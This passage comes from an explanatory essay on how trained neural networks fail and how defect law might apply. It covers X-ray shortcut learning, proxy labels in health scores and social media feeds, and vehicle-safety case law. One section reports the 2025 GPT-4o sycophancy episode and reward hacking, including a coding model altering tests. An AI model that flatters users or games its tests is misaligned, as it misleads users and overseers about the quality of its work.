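Training favoured using the background here, because any network that ignored it would have scored worse. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' examinations, so a network had to use it to get the best possible score on that data. In a clinic using the network to help with diagnosis, the ink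 wouldn't yet be there.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The same thing has happened with real medical data. Zech and colleagues worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the NIH and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They used AUC to measure how well a network detected pneumonia. AUC is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

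A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was also inflated, because pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped a lot. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, would score 0.861 on the mixed test.

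A second network, trained only to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify where it came from.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the rate was 5 per cent at both, the network scored 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Making the shortcut more reliable in the training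 data therefore raised the network's score at the hospitals it was trained on and lowered it in Indiana.

This evidence has limits. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. Networks trained at just one of the other hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates is more convincing than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 because it changed one thing at a time.

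The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several teams quickly published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt similar networks using similar data. The positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and all the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

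The networks, which predicted COVID-19 from chest X-rays, did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test particular cues. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Although the lungs in the negative image were unchanged, the new marker raised its log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million.

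They also considered whether concept shift explained the gap. X-rays in scientific papers usually show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look clear. The team relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with signs noted by a radiologist counted as positive, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks, so the complexity of the original networks did not cause it.

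Testing in a new hospital, the obvious remedy, can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. A network that used this cue would pass the external test for the wrong reason. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

Both teams mainly used DenseNet-121, an image network with about seven million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Their results show how shortcuts arise, but not how often current medical models use them, especially multimodal models that handle text and images together. The problem may not have gone away. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), drawing on earlier research, describes shortcut learning as a major reason why so few early COVID-19 models were fit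 for clinical use. It adds that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. There is no reason to expect extra data to help if it contains the same shortcut.

### When the training data doesn't settle the answer

In the cow and deer example, the background was the better cue. If the shape had also been right 95 per cent of the time, networks using either cue would have had the same test score. Training would not have strongly favoured either one, and an arbitrary factor such as the random starting weights could have determined which the network learned. This is the underspecification mentioned earlier, in which networks with equal test scores behave differently in use.

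D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits this exactly, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. But in the first case about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second less than 5 per cent. Modellers can't tell which forecast is right from the early data, however carefully they fit it, so they need outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

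Neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that they can fit the same data in many different ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photos, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photos, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated photos.

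A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, did much better on the pixelated photos, averaging 55.5 per cent. Its copies' scores still varied several times as much on those photos as on the standard test, so more data and a bigger network raised performance without removing the underspecification.

The team found a similar pattern in a medical system designed for real use, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photos. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, then tested them on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two versions whose probabilities were about equally accurate on all four familiar cameras differed markedly in that accuracy on the new one. Only 287 test images came from that camera, but the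 extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

An investigator with access to the training data can retrain the network several times to tell whether a failure is structural or the result of an underspecified process. If every copy misses hay wagons, the failure is probably structural, meaning the data made that the best-scoring behaviour. If only some copies miss them, the process was underspecified, so a better network was available but the developers' tests couldn't distinguish it from the ones that fail.

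### Are these errors bugs?

A person could notice the cues described so far, such as trees or a metal token, but some errors have no visible cause. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet a network gives the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these errors come from patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the networks that better training would remove.

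In their terms, a feature is any measurement f(x) that a network can make of an image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to the image. Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so a network will rely on a faint texture as readily as on a tail or ears if the texture predicts the label equally well.

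Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They altered each training photo very slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, then relabelled the photo with that class. If the network now classified a dog as a cat, they labelled the photo "cat". Nearly every new label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on the relabelled photos and tested it on unaltered ones.

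The new network scored 63.3 per cent when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally and 10 per cent for guessing, so it had learned something useful from the alterations. In a harder version, each class had one fixed wrong label, so that all the altered dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would have got almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned patterns that people can't see but that also occur in ordinary photos.

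Other researchers soon objected. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that, in the version with random labels, faint traces of robust features in the alterations could have accounted for at least 23.5 points of the 88 per cent accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-label version to rule this out, since its visible features point to the wrong answer.

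Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled newly trained networks less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for standard alterations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5 per cent on ordinary photos, well below chance. It had learned the wrong labels from the visible shapes, because the alterations contained nothing useful to learn. So some adversarial examples are specific to one network and have no basis in the data.

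Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples couldn't be bugs or that the dataset alone was responsible. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile but predictive patterns.

Later research has not settled how much each explanation accounts for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the invisible patterns were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the patterns as shortcuts tied to one way of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at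 once until they add up to a false signal. In small artificial networks, more overlap went with greater vulnerability. Researchers have not yet been able to run that experiment on a full-sized network because they can't control the overlap directly.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, conclude that both kinds of adversarial sample exist, probably on a continuous scale. They trained four more copies of each network from different random seeds and checked whether an altered image changed the copies' answers too. When the alterations were very small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks affected only the original network, but with larger alterations most attacks used patterns that the copies had also learned. For attacks designed to fool only one network, ordinary changes such as flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image restored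 the right answer about 86 per cent of the time.

An error shared by every model trained the same way probably reflects the data, and repeating the training is unlikely to remove it. If only one of those models makes the error, it is more like a manufacturing defect in a single part.

### Where to look for the fault

An investigator who finds a shortcut has explained the failure but has not yet found a fault. The network was working as trained. If someone made a mistake, it was most likely in choosing the training data, in validating the network or in deciding where to use it. (Wrong labels and badly chosen objectives are a separate problem.)

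With training data, a lot depends on what the developers could have known. Taking all the COVID-19 cases from one source and all the healthy patients from another was an avoidable risk that anyone who knew the sources could have seen. Developers can also test a collection before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. These networks could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available collection, by sharpness and contrast, but they detected no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

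Other shortcuts are much harder to foresee. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a network built for this hospital alone could have learned to use the scanner as a cue.

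Mistakes are often easier to show in validation. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test X-ray networks only on images from the same source as the training data. In the cow and deer example, a few hundred photos from another region would have exposed the problem. Some shortcuts still work at a different hospital, so a careful team would also edit suspicious cues, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, and check whether the answer changed. An investigator can run the same test after an accident.

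Sometimes the data and tests suit one purpose, and the mistake is to use the network for another. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays that show the condition therefore also show a tube, and a network may learn to look for the tube. It could do well on X-rays from almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere use the same treatment. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need help, because nobody has treated them yet.

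## When the training label or objective is the defect

A network can do harm because its label is the wrong thing to predict, even if it uses no shortcuts, handles the same kinds of cases in use as in training, and predicts the label accurately. Developers often can't measure the quantity that matters, such as how much care a patient needs, so they train the network on a proxy label they can measure, such as the cost of the patient's care. If cost and need differ, the network can get better at predicting cost without getting better at predicting need.

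### Two patients with equal need

Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra help for very ill patients and wants to give the places to those who need them most. It has no measure of need, but it has everyone's bills. Anna and Ben both have a need of 10. Anna sees a doctor whenever she should. Ben lives far from the clinic and loses pay when he takes time off, so he gets only 70 per cent of the care that Anna gets for the same illness. Their costs are:

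cost = need × access

Anna: 10 × 1.0 = 10

Ben: 10 × 0.7 = 7

A network predicts both costs exactly. If the hospital admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least 8, Anna gets a place and Ben doesn't. Ben's need would have to be about 11.4 for his costs to reach the cut-off. Yet the network has made no error, because training and testing both compare its predictions with costs.

The usual checks would miss this. A test at another hospital would compare the predictions with that hospital's costs, and a bigger dataset would only improve the estimate of cost. Ben's care really did cost 7, so his label is correct, unlike the scrambled hay wagon labels. Lowering the cut-off to 7 would let him in, but it would also let in everyone with full access to care and a need of 7, and they are much healthier than he is.

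Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend that developers draw a diagram of what causes what before they train anything. In this case, need and access would both have arrows leading to cost, which would show that cost doesn't measure need alone. Several different diagrams may fit the same data equally well, so somebody has to know that patients like Ben exist to draw the right one.

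### A health score that predicted spending

Companies sell scores of this kind to American hospitals and insurers, which by industry estimates apply them to roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers rarely see how the scores work, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) knew the inputs and objective of one of the most widely used, and could compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients.

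The score predicts a patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year of insurance claims. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study used the score to choose patients for a care management programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

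The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness, because people have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

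Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients received less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' practical difficulties in getting to a doctor, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Whatever the main reason, a network that predicts these costs correctly will underestimate Black patients' need.

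To estimate the gap's effect on enrolment, the team simulated removing it. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real score would be unlikely to match this increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict.

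A second experiment gives a better idea of what a maker could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
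| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label moderately affected how well each model found expensive or ill patients, and almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

The researchers contacted the maker only after finishing their analysis. The maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

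Optum, the UnitedHealth company that sells the tool, responded that cost was only one of several factors meant to guide the choice of patients, along with the doctor's judgement. The enrolment figures weaken this defence. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those among them with the worst predicted health, 26.9 per cent. In October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking the company to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it.

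### Deciding what counts as sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay and alerts staff when the risk is high. No single test shows that a patient has sepsis or when it began, so the developers had to define what the model would predict.

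The first version performed very unevenly in tests by outside researchers. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Part of the disagreement was about how to test a score that keeps changing. Some researchers judge the model by each patient's highest score, which shows little about how many alarms staff receive over time.

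The model's training target was also a problem. In 2022 Epic announced a revision that used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without adding new information. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data.

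*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for version 2, across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. That is a clear improvement, but Epic changed several things at once, so the new definition may not explain all of it. Results still varied a lot between institutions. Staff also received many alarms, and only a small share were correct, as tends to happen when a condition is uncommon.

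### Feeds trained on engagement

Social media companies train on a proxy too, but people disagree about what it is a proxy for. When someone opens an app, a ranking system has to choose among thousands of posts. In simplified form, it gives each post i a score:

score(i) = Σ wₐ × pₐ(i)

The sum runs over actions such as liking, commenting or watching to the end. The term pₐ(i) is a network's estimate of the chance that this user will take action a on post i, and wₐ is the importance the company gives that action. The network learns to make these estimates from records of what people did with earlier posts. The app shows the highest-scoring posts first.

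Suppose a teenager would watch a friend's holiday video for 20 seconds and enjoy it, but would watch a video about extreme dieting for 60 seconds and feel worse. A system trained to predict watch time will correctly predict that the teenager will watch the dieting video longer, and will put it first.

If watch time stands for what users value, this is the same problem as Ben's. But the companies sell advertising, so they profit from time in the app whether or not users are glad they spent it. A company could then say that its ranking system does what it was built to do, and a critic could agree but call the objective itself the defect. The American states that sued Meta took roughly the critic's view. According to a law scholar writing in Fortune (2026), they alleged that Meta had engineered features to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities and "maximize engagement".

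The evidence on harm is mixed. Scientific American reports that some research has found an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, with children and young people especially vulnerable. It also reports that other studies have found higher well-being among moderate users than among people who don't use social media at all. Studies like these compare people who use social media in different amounts, so they can't separate the effect of the ranking system from the effects of the rest of the app.

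Removing the ranking is a better test. When researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, they spent much less time on the apps. These users also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. This is good evidence that ranking keeps people in the app. We can learn little from it about teenagers' mental health, because the participants were adults and the researchers were mainly interested in politics.

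### What juries and judges decided about the feeds

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of these cases in favour of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at six. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

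According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been "negligent in the design or operation of their platforms". Michigan Public describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products, but negligence concerns how carefully the companies behaved, and a product can be defective even if its maker was not negligent.

It is also unclear how much ranking contributed to the verdict. K.G.M. had cited algorithmic recommendations as well as infinite scroll, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). But Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) lists endless feeds, autoplay and notifications as the features her lawyers pointed to at trial. Engineers program those features directly, and a company could remove them without retraining a model.

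The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, told the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The instruction is easy to apply to a complaint about infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts contain, but harder to apply to a complaint about ranking, because a ranking system affects people through the posts it selects.

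Meta and Google disputed causation. Their lawyers pointed to medical records that indicated abuse at home, and noted that K.G.M.'s therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The jurors only had to find that the apps were a substantial factor, not the sole cause. After the verdict, Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site.

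The companies' other defence is that their choices about what to show are legally protected speech. Kuhl rejected this argument before the trial and again in June 2026, when she refused to overturn the verdict. According to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), she found ample evidence for the verdict and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment shielded the companies. A Meta spokesperson quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* said the plaintiffs' theory was an attempt to "improperly circumvent" both. Meta appealed in July.

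The speech defence may depend on how a feed works. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression. It left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A system trained purely on engagement comes close to that description, so relying on engagement, already a questionable proxy, could also weaken the platform's claim to protection.

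Other cases ended without establishing whether the algorithms were defective. In the second Los Angeles trial, Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap followed on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That state's allegations concerned a trained ranking system more directly. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes its claim that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children. But the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety, which did not require it to decide whether the algorithms were defective.

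A federal trial of the states' claims began in Oakland in August. The jury was only advisory, and the judge would have made the final ruling (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). In the trial's second week, Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories, and the judge approved the deal. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026).

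Most of the settlement's terms concern visible features, such as night-time blocks and a ban on showing teenagers how many likes a post has. The California Attorney General also lists one that deals with the objective itself, an option for users under 18 to have a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. Teenagers will have to opt in, and the settlement doesn't establish that the personalised feed was defective.

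### How an extra reward made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, OpenAI trains it further with rewards. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and various signals rate them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. If rₖ is the rating from signal k and vₖ is its weight, the total reward in a simple version is

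reward = Σ vₖ × rₖ

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and two signals rate the possible answers out of 10:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Reward, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Praises the plan | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

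The numbers are invented, but they show how training can start to favour flattery without any change in what either signal measures. OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause.

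OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data used in training, so flattery was likely to score well for the same reason it had before. A health score based on cost likewise passes a test based on cost. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

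The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials looked good. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

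Researchers call this mistake reward misspecification, meaning that the reward ranks behaviours differently from how the developers would. In a well-known early example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game but rewarded it for points rather than for finishing the race. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, even as its boat caught fire.

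Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a gap. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to alter the tests. Developers can fix that loophole, because nobody wanted altered tests to count. The flattery was harder to classify, because users did approve of those answers and OpenAI still regards their feedback as useful. The company had to decide how much weight to give approval relative to everything else.

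Unlike the makers of the car that hit the hay wagon, OpenAI had written down how its product should behave. Its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The update worked as trained but departed from the Model Spec, so it was a malfunction under the broader definitions.

### Is a bad proxy a design defect?

The objective is a strong candidate for a design defect because a person chose it, which is not true of the weights. The health score rated Black patients as healthier than they were. No one specified that result, but it followed from someone's decision that the score should predict cost. That decision affected every copy, and the experiments showed that the maker could change it without altering the rest of the training process.

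Many parties may still share responsibility for the choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. If a company sells a score as a forecast of spending, a hospital that treats it as a measure of need may have made the mistake. But researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients in the United States received less care for the same needs, so a maker who knew what hospitals used the score for had good reason to check whether it understated those patients' needs.

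US courts often ask whether there was a reasonable alternative design, and a model trained on a different label is an unusually concrete one. The alternatives to the health score used records the hospital already had. Training on chronic conditions lowered the top group's share of total costs from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent, which matters to an insurer trying to find its most expensive patients. But these programmes mainly work by preventing emergencies, and the group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent. Developers would also have to pay for the medical expertise needed to build a good label. Chronic conditions are still a proxy, since a patient who never sees a doctor has none on record, so it would be unfair to demand a label that measured need perfectly.

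For GPT-4o, the better alternative was the previous version, which OpenAI could restore in about a day. The sepsis model is a weaker case, because doctors themselves disagree about when sepsis starts. For feeds, an alternative is easy to build, but people disagree about its drawbacks. A chronological feed would probably reduce the time people spend in the app, and so the advertising revenue. Whether a court should count that lost revenue as a cost of the safer design or as part of the complaint depends on what it thinks the feed is for. The untrustworthy posts in the 2020 experiment are also a drawback for users.

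Even a clear design defect would not entitle everyone it affected to compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive doesn't treat discrimination by itself as damage, so a patient like Ben would need to show an injury. He would also have to prove that a better label would have put him on the programme and that the extra care would have prevented the injury. He may never find out that he had a score.

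## How US vehicle-safety law defines a defect

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), NHTSA can order a recall because vehicles perform dangerously, even if nobody has been injured and no broken part has been found. Often it doesn't need to explain why the vehicles perform that way. This approach suits learned driving behaviour fairly well, although the form makers use to report defects is still designed as if a part were to blame.

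### A defect in "performance"

The U.S. Code's *§ 30102. Definitions* states that a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The definition is circular, but it lists performance separately from components and materials, so a car can be defective because of how it behaves, even if every part matches its design drawing.

The word "performance" was a late addition to the definition. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, traced its history in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a leading decision on vehicle defects. The Senate's bill had covered defects in "design, construction, components or materials", which a Senate report explained as an error or mistake in design, manufacture or assembly. Under that wording, someone would have had to find the mistake to show a defect.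 The House added "performance" to its final bill and Congress kept it, but neither the House report nor the joint report of the two chambers explained what it was meant to cover.

For a recall, the defect must also relate to safety. Congress defined motor vehicle safety as performance that protects people from an "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Senators chose the word "unreasonable" so that regulators would weigh safety against cost. A car that drives into hay wagons because its network doesn't recognise them could meet both conditions even if its camera, brakes and code all work correctly.

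### The truck wheels that GM blamed on overloading

The 1975 case known as *Wheels* concerned an optional three-piece wheel, made by Kelsey-Hayes, that General Motors sold on about 200,000 pickup trucks for the 1960 to 1965 model years. Some of the wheels failed suddenly on the road. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an accident that had injured someone, and the agency opened an investigation. Its engineers believed the wheels had manufacturing defects. GM called the metallurgical findings "absolutely unfounded" and blamed owners for overloading their trucks, especially with camper bodies.

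GM offered free replacements for the trucks with campers or other special bodies, but refused to declare all of the wheels defective. The government sued, relying essentially on the number of failures. In sworn statements, 160 owners reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 by contacting every owner known to have reported one. GM had fitted 810,000 of the wheels, so even the higher figure was less than 0.2 per cent of them.

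The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures was a defect regardless of the cause. GM argued that only failures in trucks loaded within the limits in the owner's manual should count. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes owner abuse that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The court excluded ordinary ageing, such as worn tyres and burnt-out bulbs, and gross abuse, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds.

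The court explained in a footnote that a "significant" number of failures means only a number that isn't trivial ("non-de minimis"), and that the failures normally won't be a substantial percentage of the parts produced. Judges should consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on it.

The government doesn't have to identify an engineering or manufacturing error. If a part is meant to last as long as the vehicle and the government shows a significant number of failures, the court presumes they happened in normal use unless the maker proves that gross abuse caused them. GM would have found that hard to prove. One of its lawyers had told officials that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate on every truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although with these wheels the real limit was between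 5,500 and 6,700, depending on the tyres. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. Still, the court decided that GM was entitled to a trial on the question of abuse. It settled the test and sent the case back without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

The government doesn't have to explain the failures, which is a great help with neural networks because investigators can't read the cause from the weights. If a model of car kept hitting hay wagons, the government could rely on the record of crashes. Counting failures could be harder than it was in *Wheels*, though. A collapsed wheel has clearly failed, but somebody has to decide whether overlooking a wagon in thick fog or braking for a shadow counts as a failure.

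The rule on foreseeable abuse matters most for cars that need a supervising driver. Looking at a phone while the car steers is much like putting a large camper on a pickup: the manual may forbid it, but the maker knows that people will do it. (NHTSA later took this approach to Tesla's Autopilot.)

The court also noted that a part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because the police use their cars differently. By the same reasoning, a network that fails to detect hay wagons might be defective in cars sold to farmers but acceptable in a taxi confined to a city centre.

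### How much risk is unreasonable

Two decisions from 1977 made it harder for makers to argue that a known defect was too rare to matter. One was the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *Pitman Arms*, which concerned a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs whose failure could make the driver lose control. GM presented a forecast of expected injuries over the cars' remaining life, but the majority concluded that the government should have won without a trial. Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, agreed that GM's victory in the lower court should be overturned but wanted a new trial.

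The other case, *Carburetors*, was about engine fires. GM accepted that its Quadrajet carburettor was defective but argued before the D.C. Circuit that the risk might not be unreasonable. The court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many with a hazard this dangerous. It considered expected future harm, whereas *Wheels* had considered past failures.

The *Pitman Arms* majority also wrote that a defect is on its face an unreasonable risk if it is "systematic" and "prevalent in a particular class" of vehicles. A learned error fits this description almost perfectly, because every car with the same weights has it. Taken literally, though, this test could make any shared error with serious consequences a safety defect, and every driving network makes some errors. The court had accepted in *Wheels* that makers need not design vehicles that never fail.

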